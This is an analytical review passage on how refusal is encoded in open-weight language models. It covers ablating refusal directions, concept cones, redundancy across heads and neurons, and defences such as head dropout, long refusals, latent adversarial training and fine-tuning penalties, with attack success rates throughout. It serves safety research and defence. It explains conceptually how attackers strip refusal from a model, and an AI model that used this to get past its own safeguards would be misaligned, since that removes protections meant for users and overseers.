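In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, all with publicly available weights. For each model, they recorded the residual stream near the end of the prompt on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

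refusal direction = average stream on harmful requests − average stream on harmless requests

If the stream were only three numbers long and averaged (4, 1, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 3) on harmless ones, the direction would be (3, 0, −1). For any request, the stream has a single value along this direction, which tends to be higher when the model refuses.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests, but stopping refusals took edits at every layer.

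The result shows that refusal in these models depended on the direction, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal, and that other models may work differently. A difference of averages also includes any other difference between the two sets of requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed such a direction from seven models. The models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 3 to 8 points.

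### Ten heads and one channel

Suppose ten heads in a made-up model each add 0.3 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total is at least 1.0.

| What the model loses | Total along the direction | Does it refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.0 | Yes |
| Six heads | 1.2 | Yes |
| Six heads, and the other four double their output | 2.4 | Yes |
| Seven heads | 0.9 | No |
| The direction | 0 | No |
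| The direction, and all ten heads double their output | 0 | No |

The model can lose six heads even without self-repair, and self-repair would give it a larger margin. But neither the extra heads nor self-repair helps if an attacker removes the refusal direction, because all the heads write to that direction and removing it erases their contributions, however large.

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, looks like a real case of this. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much each of its heads specifically contributes to the refusal direction just before the reply begins, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The largest contributor supplied 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLP layers supplied 38% of what the model writes along the direction at that point. One of the top ten heads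 pushed against refusal, and none of the ten read a clear signal of harm.

An edit that targeted the refusal direction at a single layer cut OLMo-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.5% to zero, even though 67 attention heads contribute to that direction. The study did not remove the heads themselves, so it doesn't show how many the model could lose and still refuse such requests.

The study describes OLMo-3's refusal as "a refusal cone rather than a single direction", meaning that refusal involves a range of directions. But the study ranked the heads by their contributions to one direction, and the number of contributing heads does not show how many directions there are.

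Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction from the outputs of selected components rather than from the stream. Each component was either one MLP layer or all the attention heads in one layer. The team looked for a small set of components that would reproduce most of the effect, then tried editing only the components outside that set.

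| Model | Share of components in the set | Share of the full effect from editing the set | Attack success rate from editing only the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Qwen3-4B encode refusal more redundantly, because editing the leftover components still had some effect. I would expect redundancy to produce the opposite pattern.

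 If the two groups of components could substitute for each other, like the inputs to an OR gate, editing either group alone would do little. In Qwen3-4B, editing either group weakened refusal, so the model seems to need both. Its refusal signal is more spread out than Gemma's, but spreading a signal over more components creates redundancy only if the total exceeds what refusal requires. (Some of the 34.6% may also be requests that the intact model would have answered.)

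### Leaving out the strongest layer

In a July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher tested whether refusal depends on one particular layer. Removing the strongest layer's refusal direction throughout the model gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful requests. Removing a separate direction at each of the 32 layers also gave 97%, and doing so at every layer except the strongest gave 98%. The researcher concluded that the model implements refusal redundantly across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

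Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. The judge also relied on words such as "cannot", and the few replies it counted as refusals in the first two tests were actually answers. But a finer measure, based on how likely the reply is to open with a refusal, was −0.98 with all the layers edited and −0.96 with all but the strongest edited. So leaving out that layer made almost no difference.

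This doesn't show that refusal is redundant, because the earlier edits have already removed the signal from the stream that the omitted layer receives. The edit at the next layer also removes most of whatever the omitted layer adds, provided that neighbouring layers have similar directions.

For example, suppose each of the ten heads in the made-up model is in its own layer, and we remove the direction after every layer except the sixth. The sixth head adds 0.3, the seventh adds another 0.3, and the next edit removes both. The total never exceeds 0.6 and ends at zero, so the model doesn't refuse. The result would be the same if refusal needed the full 3.0, which would make every head necessary and leave no redundancy.

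Editing only one layer is more informative. When Reblitz-Richardson did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal fell only from 90% to 47.5%, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 100% to zero. Other layers in Llama may have supplied enough of the signal to sustain some refusals, which would be a form of redundancy, but the chosen direction may also have been a poor fit. Removing that direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it, so the direction carried more than refusal.

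Removing the refusal direction at a single layer can also increase refusals instead of reducing them. In another test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed it from the residual stream after a different layer, and the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model switched from answering to refusing on 33 requests and from refusing to answering on 17.

One possible reason is that removing a direction sets the stream's value along it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If harmful requests averaged −2 and harmless ones −6, zero would be even further from the harmless average than a typical harmful request is. The study did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the 17 new answers. The same problem makes zero ablation of a head hard to interpret.

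### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging and found many that worked. They describe these directions as a concept cone, which contains every combination of a few basic directions at right angles to one another, as long as none has a negative weight:

direction in the cone = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

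They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models. Larger models may support more dimensions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

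Removing just one direction in the five-dimensional cone was often enough to make the model answer. This suggests that the directions are not backups for one another, because if they were, the remaining ones would have sustained refusal. A cone therefore gives an attacker more ways to break refusal without necessarily adding backups.

Directions at right angles can also depend on each other. Removing one doesn't immediately change the residual stream's value along the other, but it can do so in later layers, which compute their outputs from the altered stream. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B with the direction obtained by averaging and another at right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

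They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions u and v pass if removing one leaves the stream's alignment with the other unchanged at every layer:

cos(stream, v) = cos(stream after removing u, v), and the same with u and v exchanged

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately passed this test with one another and with the averaged direction. Removing any one of them broke refusal far more often than removing a random direction, though the ones they found later had less effect.

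In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together raised the attack success rate further, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the averaged direction. Some refusals evidently failed only after several directions were removed. This is better evidence of redundancy than the cones are, although an attacker who can remove one direction can probably remove four.

The directions may be less distinct than they appear in the test. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the averaged direction. They also enforced independence only at the last token of harmful requests.

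### Independent directions or estimates of one?

Finding several directions that affect refusal isn't enough to show that a model has several channels for it. The directions could all be imperfect estimates of the same one. Suppose the made-up model has one true refusal direction carrying a signal of 3.0, and a researcher removes an estimate that has cosine similarity c with it. The signal that remains is

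signal left = 3.0 × (1 − c²)

| Cosine similarity with the true direction | Signal left | Does it refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | No |
| 0.80 | 1.08 | Yes |
| 0.71 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | Yes |

Removing an estimated direction that has a similarity of 0.71 to the true one leaves half of the signal, and the model still refuses. The edit has missed part of a single direction, but a researcher might conclude that a second direction had taken over. If five heads instead wrote to each of two independent directions, removing one direction exactly would also leave half of the signal, or 1.5, but that half would come from the other direction.

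Removing several directions together helps show whether they are independent or estimates of the same thing. Removing independent directions together should weaken refusal more than removing the best one alone, and Wollschläger and colleagues found this for the directions that passed their test. When they instead combined averaged directions from different layers, the attack success rate did not improve, so those directions are probably estimates of the same thing.

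Refusal directions calculated from different languages also seem to be estimates of a single direction, so a model that refuses in many languages doesn't have a separate safeguard for each. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages besides English and found that the directions were nearly parallel across languages. Removing the direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in the other languages where the models had refused reliably.

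The evidence for a single refusal direction is more mixed when models refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated 11 directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

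Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the three models refuse most requests, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. But removing any one of them from Gemma overturned at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of request together overturned 81.1%. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% for Llama-3-8B, and 73.5% and 87.1% for a Qwen model.

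One would expect this if each direction combined a shared part with a part of its own. Suppose all 11 have a similarity of 0.71 with a shared direction and their remaining parts are unrelated. Any two then have a similarity of 0.5, about the typical value in Gemma. Removing one leaves 1.5 of the made-up model's 3.0, so the model still refuses. Averaging all 11 mostly cancels the unrelated parts, and removing the average leaves only 0.25. Adding a direction is easier, because a large enough amount of any of the 11 pushes the shared signal past the threshold.

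Joad and colleagues found further support for a shared part when they broke the stream down into simpler features. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds. Their results for safety requests are harder to interpret, because they report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but overturned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the mixed set. They also cite Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. These backups would protect refusal from the removal of a direction only if they acted through a different direction.

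In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as those about fictional people. They matched the wording closely so that differences in topic would not distort the comparison. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models.

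But the two kinds of refusal were not interchangeable. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the model's internal state detected the other kind with 81–86% accuracy, while one trained on the other kind detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. The models seem to have a large component shared by both kinds of refusal and smaller components specific to each, so neither "one direction" nor "two independent directions" describes them well.

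### A model that no tested direction could break

GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, is the clearest exception to the single-direction result. Reblitz-Richardson tested three averaged directions on held-out harmful requests. Removing the direction computed at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing the one computed at the last token of the model's reasoning turned none. Removing the direction averaged over the whole reasoning eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases could have counted these incoherent outputs as successful attacks.

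The study concludes that no single direction removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, but it tested only three directions, all calculated by averaging. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most averaged directions in Qwen 2.5 models had side effects too large for a successful attack, while optimisation gave them more directions to choose from. A better direction might therefore exist in GPT-OSS-20B too.

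The model's reasoning may also help it withstand these edits. A model that reasons before answering can reconsider a request over many tokens and reread its earlier conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson found that the model could still change its decision while reasoning. Arguments inserted into the reasoning made it refuse all seven harmless requests and answer six out of ten harmful ones (five out of ten in a repeat). If refusal depends on what the model has written, the reasoning is another channel that many components share, and an attacker who can alter it may not need to find a refusal direction.

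## Training a model to spread safety over more heads

Developers did not plan whatever redundancy refusal has in today's models, but they could train a model to keep refusing when some of its parts are missing. Huang and colleagues tried this by switching off random attention heads during safety training. Afterwards, the models could lose more heads and still refuse, and they gave far fewer harmful answers under attack. But the researchers did not repeat the training with all heads left on for comparison, and later studies of neurons suggest that ordinary refusal training could account for most of such a gain.

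### The evidence that safety was concentrated

The evidence comes from the experiment in which Huang and colleagues masked heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which weakened refusal in all four. They scored the heads separately for each of 50 harmful requests:

score of head h = |output of h · refusal direction| ÷ length of refusal direction

They then masked the highest-scoring heads and used another model to judge the replies. In one example, they masked 50 heads in Llama-3, about 5% of the total.

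The ranking was fairly stable. In Llama-2, a few heads were among the top 50 for every request. The top heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas the heads that Zhou and colleagues identified were in early layers.

The study did not mask random heads for comparison, so some of the effect could come from general damage. The score also ignores sign, so a head that makes refusal less likely can rank as high as one that promotes it. The harmfulness rate is also hard to interpret when many heads are masked, because some of the harmless replies aren't refusals. With 150 heads masked, Qwen began 36% of its replies by saying that it wasn't sure what the user meant, and with 200 masked, 46%.

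### Attention head dropout

The training method is a form of dropout, which may also contribute to self-repair in models like GPT-2. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, decide at random whether to keep each head. At a dropout rate of 0.5, every head has an even chance.
2. Set the outputs of the dropped heads to zero, for every token and every example in the batch.
3. Divide the outputs of the remaining heads by 1 − rate, which here doubles them, so that the layer's total output stays the same on average.
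4. Update the weights to make the desired reply more probable, then draw new masks for the next batch.

After training, all the heads stay on.

The made-up model from the previous section shows why this training should spread refusal over more heads. The model refuses if its heads' total contribution along the refusal direction is at least 1.0, and the total is 3.0 with all heads present. The table gives the chance that randomly masking heads at a rate of 0.5, then applying the doubling in step 3, stops the model from refusing.

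| Heads that share the signal | Contribution of each | Chance that refusal fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1% |

Each failure raises the training loss, so training should favour the arrangements lower in the table. But nothing in the method discourages all ten heads from writing to the same direction, which an attacker could remove. Random masks also rarely resemble a targeted attack, because the chance of dropping any particular eight heads at once is only 1 in 256.

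Huang and colleagues trained on 256 harmful instructions compiled by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. That paper argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and Huang and colleagues extended the argument from tokens to heads. The target replies came from each model itself. To preserve general ability, they also trained on each model's own replies to ordinary instructions, with no dropout:

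training loss = 0.2 × loss on harmful requests (rate 0.5) + 0.8 × loss on ordinary requests (rate 0)

They chose a high rate because the models had already been safety-trained and would need a strong intervention to spread safety over more heads. They say in a footnote that rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of ability, but give no figures.

### Results on four models

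After training, Huang and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction and ranked the heads again, so the removal test targeted the heads the new models relied on. As the researchers removed heads, harmful answers increased much more gradually than before training.

They also tried four published attacks that rewrite or add to a harmful request. Two evolve whole prompts, one optimises a string of extra text, and one adapts its prompts using the model's probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after the training.

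| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen | Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved prompts, version 1 | 38 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.7 |
| Evolved prompts, version 2 | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| Optimised text | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Adapted prompts | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

The models kept most of their general ability. In 24 of 28 benchmark comparisons, the score changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The largest loss was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on a set of science questions.

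The training barely changed how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama-2 refused 81.05% of them after the training, up from 79.08% before it, and the other three models refused slightly fewer than before.

However, that test used models with all their heads. During training, heads were missing only for harmful requests, where the target reply was usually a refusal. The models could have learned to refuse any request when heads are missing, which would look like redundancy in the removal test. Huang and colleagues did not rule this out by checking whether the models still answer harmless requests after heads are removed. Learning to refuse when heads are missing would not explain the resistance to attack prompts, since those leave every head in place.

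### How much does ordinary refusal training achieve?

All these comparisons are with the original models, which had no extra training. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results for the same fine-tuning without dropout, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from spreading refusal over more heads and how much from training on 256 more examples of refusing. The study also did not test whether the new models resist later fine-tuning.

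No one seems to have published a replication of attention head dropout, but several 2026 studies have tried the same idea with MLP neurons. One of them includes the missing control. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, found the 8,000 neurons that most supported refusal and kept them switched off throughout training. They also dropped 15% of the other neurons at random. They then pruned safety neurons from the trained models and counted harmful answers to 313 requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

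| Training | Harmful answers after pruning |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 279 |
| A standard safety-training method | 245 |
| Refusal fine-tuning with neither kind of mask, or with only one | 21–38 |
| Refusal fine-tuning with both kinds of mask | 9 |

Fine-tuning without masks therefore achieved at least 89% of the reduction. Adding the masks cut the remaining harmful answers by more than half. Extra safety training doesn't always bring this benefit, since the standard method did much worse than fine-tuning without masks. However, Xie and colleagues used the standard method's published settings without adjusting them.

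*Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026) combines preference training, in which a model learns to favour one reply over another, with route locking, a step meant to preserve refusal when an attack disables the usual safety neurons. After pruning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an attack success rate of 70.6% with no defence, 21.1% with preference training alone, and 3.5% with both. Preference training alone achieved about three-quarters of the reduction. Route locking, the counterpart of the masks, accounted for the rest, which is a larger share than the masks contributed.

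If the same is true of attention heads, most of the improvement that Huang and colleagues found would have occurred without dropout. But the neuron studies measured resistance to pruning, and dropout's share of the improvement could be different for attack prompts.

### Spare neurons, but still one direction

Training can create real backups for refusal. When Xie and colleagues pruned the dominant refusal neurons from a trained Qwen2.5-7B, other neurons took over, and the model still refused after a second round of pruning. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they had also applied masks to ordinary requests during training, so masking was not a cue for refusal. After pruning, the Qwen model still answered every harmless request in their test, and a trained Llama-3.2-3B answered 95%.

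Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, point out that a fixed list of safety neurons goes out of date as training changes the model. Their method periodically finds the safety neurons again, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them, so that refusal keeps spreading to new neurons. They report attack success rates near zero in three language models. But the method switches neurons off only on harmful requests, so it could also teach a model to treat switched-off neurons as a reason to refuse.

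As argued in the previous section, extra components offer little protection if they all write to one refusal direction. Xie and colleagues tested this by removing the direction from their trained models. The trained Qwen2.5-7B then gave 289 harmful answers out of 313, almost as many as the original model's 299. The trained model had given only 9 after pruning. Training had made refusal redundant across neurons but not across directions.

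In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, removing the direction produced 133 harmful answers in the original model, 55 after the standard safety training and 17 after the full method. So spreading refusal over neurons may sometimes also make it less dependent on one direction, but this model depended on the direction less to begin with. Huang and colleagues did not test removing the refusal direction from their models.

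### Longer and more varied refusals

Another approach is to change what the model writes when it refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that the short, formulaic wording of most refusals makes refusal depend on one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer replies, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal, and the reason for it. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability.

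They then removed the averaged direction that lowered refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent.

| Model | Refusal after removal, original | Refusal after removal, long refusals | Coherent replies after removal, long refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The original models stayed fully coherent after the removal. The attack also did more damage to the retrained models' general knowledge, lowering MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points in Llama-2 and 5.2 points in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 points in the originals. One would expect this if refusal had become more entangled with other abilities.

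This study also lacks a control model trained on the same requests with ordinary short refusals. But Xie and colleagues' Qwen model was also trained on refusals, and removing the direction still defeated it. The form of the refusals therefore probably matters, although the Qwen models in the two studies differ in size.

It is less clear whether long refusals work by spreading the signal. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests, not the number of directions refusal used. Removing the refusal direction shrank this distance by 26–38% in the original models and by 10–18% in the retrained ones. The smaller reduction could mean that the signal had spread to other directions, or that the removed direction was a poor estimate of the one the retrained models used for refusal.

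The researchers may have estimated the direction poorly. They calculated it at the end of the request, just before the reply begins, but the retrained models start with a neutral overview and refuse only later, so some of the decision to refuse may happen while the model is writing. The judge could also have marked a reply as safe when it gave the overview and then failed to refuse.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, provides more direct evidence that varied refusals spread the signal. The study measures spread by the stable rank of the differences between the model's states on harmful requests and its average state on harmless ones:

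stable rank = total squared size of the differences ÷ squared size along the largest direction

The stable rank is 1 if all the differences lie along the same direction, and higher if they are more spread out. Labunets trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using sets of refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. He compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then overturned fewer refusals.

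Long refusals that begin by describing the topic naturally have varied openings, so the same effect may have helped Abu Shairah and colleagues' models. But the experiment is small and did not test removing several directions at once. Labunets himself thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Does concentration make refusal weaker?

Latent adversarial training appears to concentrate the refusal signal rather than spread it. The method disturbs the model's internal activations in whatever way most increases its errors, and trains the model to respond well anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat and found, contrary to their expectation, that refusal became less dispersed. The two largest components accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the model's states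 differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in a version trained to cope with disturbances to its input encodings.

Most of this increase in concentration came from the second component, which grew from 5% to 20%, while the largest component grew only from 49% to 54%. An attack that removes one direction might therefore be only slightly more effective after the change.

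Abbas and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from each model and also tried some of these directions on the other models. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained with disturbed inputs | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
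| Trained with disturbed activations (latent) | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When the same direction is removed from all three models, the one given latent adversarial training refuses most often, though its lead over the input-trained model is small. In the first column, it refuses slightly less often than the original model, but that difference is within the margin of error, and the column compares models under different attacks. Removing the latent-trained model's direction is also the most effective attack on every model.

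Latent adversarial training thus seems to have made the refusal direction easier to estimate accurately without weakening refusal itself. For the model trained with disturbed inputs, the model's own direction was probably a poor estimate, because its refusal rate fell from 38.1% to 13.7% when the researchers used a better direction. The model was therefore less robust than the higher rate suggested.

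In other experiments, latent adversarial training produced much larger gains but had a drawback. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) compared several defences in six models. For each model before and after latent adversarial training, the table gives the attack success rate with the refusal direction removed and the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the intact model answered.

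| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% → 6.8% | 94.8% → 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% → 0% | 80.4% → 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% → 4.2% | 94.0% → 63.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% → 59.2% | 96.8% → 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% → 0% | 94.8% → 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% → 0% | 98.0% → 0.4% |

All six models answered fewer harmless requests. GLM-4 kept answering most of them but gained the least protection. The Qwen and Yi models could barely hold a conversation. Much of the apparent robustness may therefore come from models refusing or failing to answer almost anything, regardless of how they represent refusal. In Llama-3, an automated search for harmful weight edits still reached an attack success rate of 82.3%.

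Robustness doesn't always require this trade-off. The RepBend method, which also changes a model's internal representations during training, reduced Llama-3's attack success rate to 4.8% while the model answered 98.4% of the harmless requests. But it worked less well elsewhere, leaving Mistral-7B at 81.0%.

Neither spread nor concentration reliably predicts robustness in these experiments, partly because some studies measure spread over heads or neurons and others measure it over directions. The amount of variation along a direction also doesn't determine how much refusal depends on it.

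### Training several refusal directions

If the shared direction is the weak point, a developer could train the model to refuse without it. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that any existing redundancy between refusal directions is "not functional", because removing one direction still disables refusal in the models they tested. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the residual stream on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then finds another direction, removes both, and repeats the process. On harmless requests, it leaves the directions in place and trains the model to stay close to its original behaviour.

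Unlike attention head dropout, this method trains the model to cope with losing an entire channel. Coalson and Hong report that the trained models had several directions that could each support refusal. On average, six kinds of attack prompt succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests.

As with dropout, the test is whether refusal survives an attack that adapts to the new model. Muhamed and colleagues attacked Llama-3 models with other trained defences by repeatedly estimating and removing new directions. The attack success rate eventually reached 58% for RepBend, the most robust of these defences. They did not test Coalson and Hong's method, whose models may resist the attack for longer because they were trained to refuse with several directions missing.

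## Does redundancy protect safety against fine-tuning?

Coalson and Hong report some of the clearest evidence of working backups for refusal. In their version of Llama-3-8B, removing all ten refusal directions found during training raised the attack success rate only from 0 to 1%. In a comparison model trained by removing just the newest direction at each step, the rate rose to 97%. But backups against one kind of damage may not help against another, since the first model still answered more than 80% of harmful requests when the test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply.

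Fine-tuning differs from ablation because it can change the backup parts as well as the main ones, along with anything they share. Ablation leaves the remaining parts unchanged, so they can compensate for the damage.

In the made-up model, ten heads each add 0.3 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total is at least 1.0. The table compares removing six heads with three changes that fine-tuning could make.

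| Change | Total | Total needed | Does it refuse? | Possible if the ten heads' weights are frozen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six heads removed | 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes | – |
| All ten heads contribute 70% less | 0.9 | 1.0 | No | Yes, if earlier layers change the heads' input |
| Another component starts to add −2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Later layers need a stronger signal | 3.0 | 3.1 | No | Yes |

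A dormant backup wouldn't stay unchanged for long during fine-tuning either. In the formula Gong and colleagues use for their impossibility proof, the gradient for the backup is (1 − q) × w, which is zero while the main heads work normally (q = 1). If fine-tuning weakens the main heads to q = 0.5, the gradient rises to half of w, so training changes the backup too. The backup might delay the loss of refusal but wouldn't prevent it.

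### Freezing the weights behind refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested whether protecting the weights behind refusal protects refusal itself. They first looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusal but not for general ability. They scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on replies to ordinary instructions:

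importance of a weight = average over examples of |weight × ∂loss / ∂weight|

Each weight's score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The method then selects the weights that score highly on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

Less than 3% of the weights remained. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Random guessing would score about 0.38, so a fall to 0.5 would still be a substantial loss. When Wei and colleagues skipped the second step and removed the top-scoring safety weights, accuracy fell to about 0.35. They also analysed directions within each weight matrix instead of single weights, and found that fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, about 2.5%, were critical for safety.

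Refusal depended on these few weights even though many heads carried information about harm. For more than half of the 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier could use the head's output to distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads whose outputs gave the highest accuracy weakened refusal less than removing the isolated weights did, for the same loss of general ability. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that many heads still carry information about harm after refusal has failed.

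If so few weights matter, an obvious defence is to keep them fixed, or frozen, while the rest of the model trains. Wei and colleagues froze the top-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
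| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or more examples, freezing nearly half of the weights did not help, and freezing two-thirds helped only slightly. Freezing any two-thirds of a model would probably slow its training, so even the benefit with ten examples may have little to do with which weights were frozen.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. They did not look for these pathways, and the made-up model shows that they may not be needed. The frozen weights could receive a weaker signal from earlier layers, or a later layer could outweigh their contribution. Either way, fine-tuning can easily get around a small protected region when everything near it can change.

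### Many ways to restore harmful answers

Redundancy in a model's weights can also help an attacker, because many different weight settings produce nearly the same behaviour. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples while enforcing limits that other researchers had proposed as defences.

One limit kept the weights close to their original values. Between training steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights hardly changed (0.90 and 0.88), but the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless fine-tuning moved the weights more than twice as far. Another limit kept the model's internal states close to the original ones. Their distance from the original states also stayed nearly constant between steps 120 and 480, while harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%. Finally, Lu and colleagues confined training to small, randomly chosen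 sets of directions, and the training still restored harmful answers in every trial. If only a few directions could do this, random choices should usually have missed them.

Their own defence protects a point that every route has to pass through, the final state from which the model calculates its next-token scores. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

training loss = loss on the user's data + λ × average squared change in the final state on a few harmful requests

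The user's data consisted of 700 to 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After 20 passes through the data, undefended models gave harmful replies 71% of the time on average. The rate was 25–63% with four other defences and 6% with the penalty. A shared channel makes refusal easy to remove by ablation, but here it also means the defender has only one channel to protect.

The penalty works only if the defender runs the training, as a company does when customers fine-tune its model through a paid service. Anyone who has the weights can leave the penalty out. The penalty also amounts to continued safety training, so it doesn't make the original model more durable.

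### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

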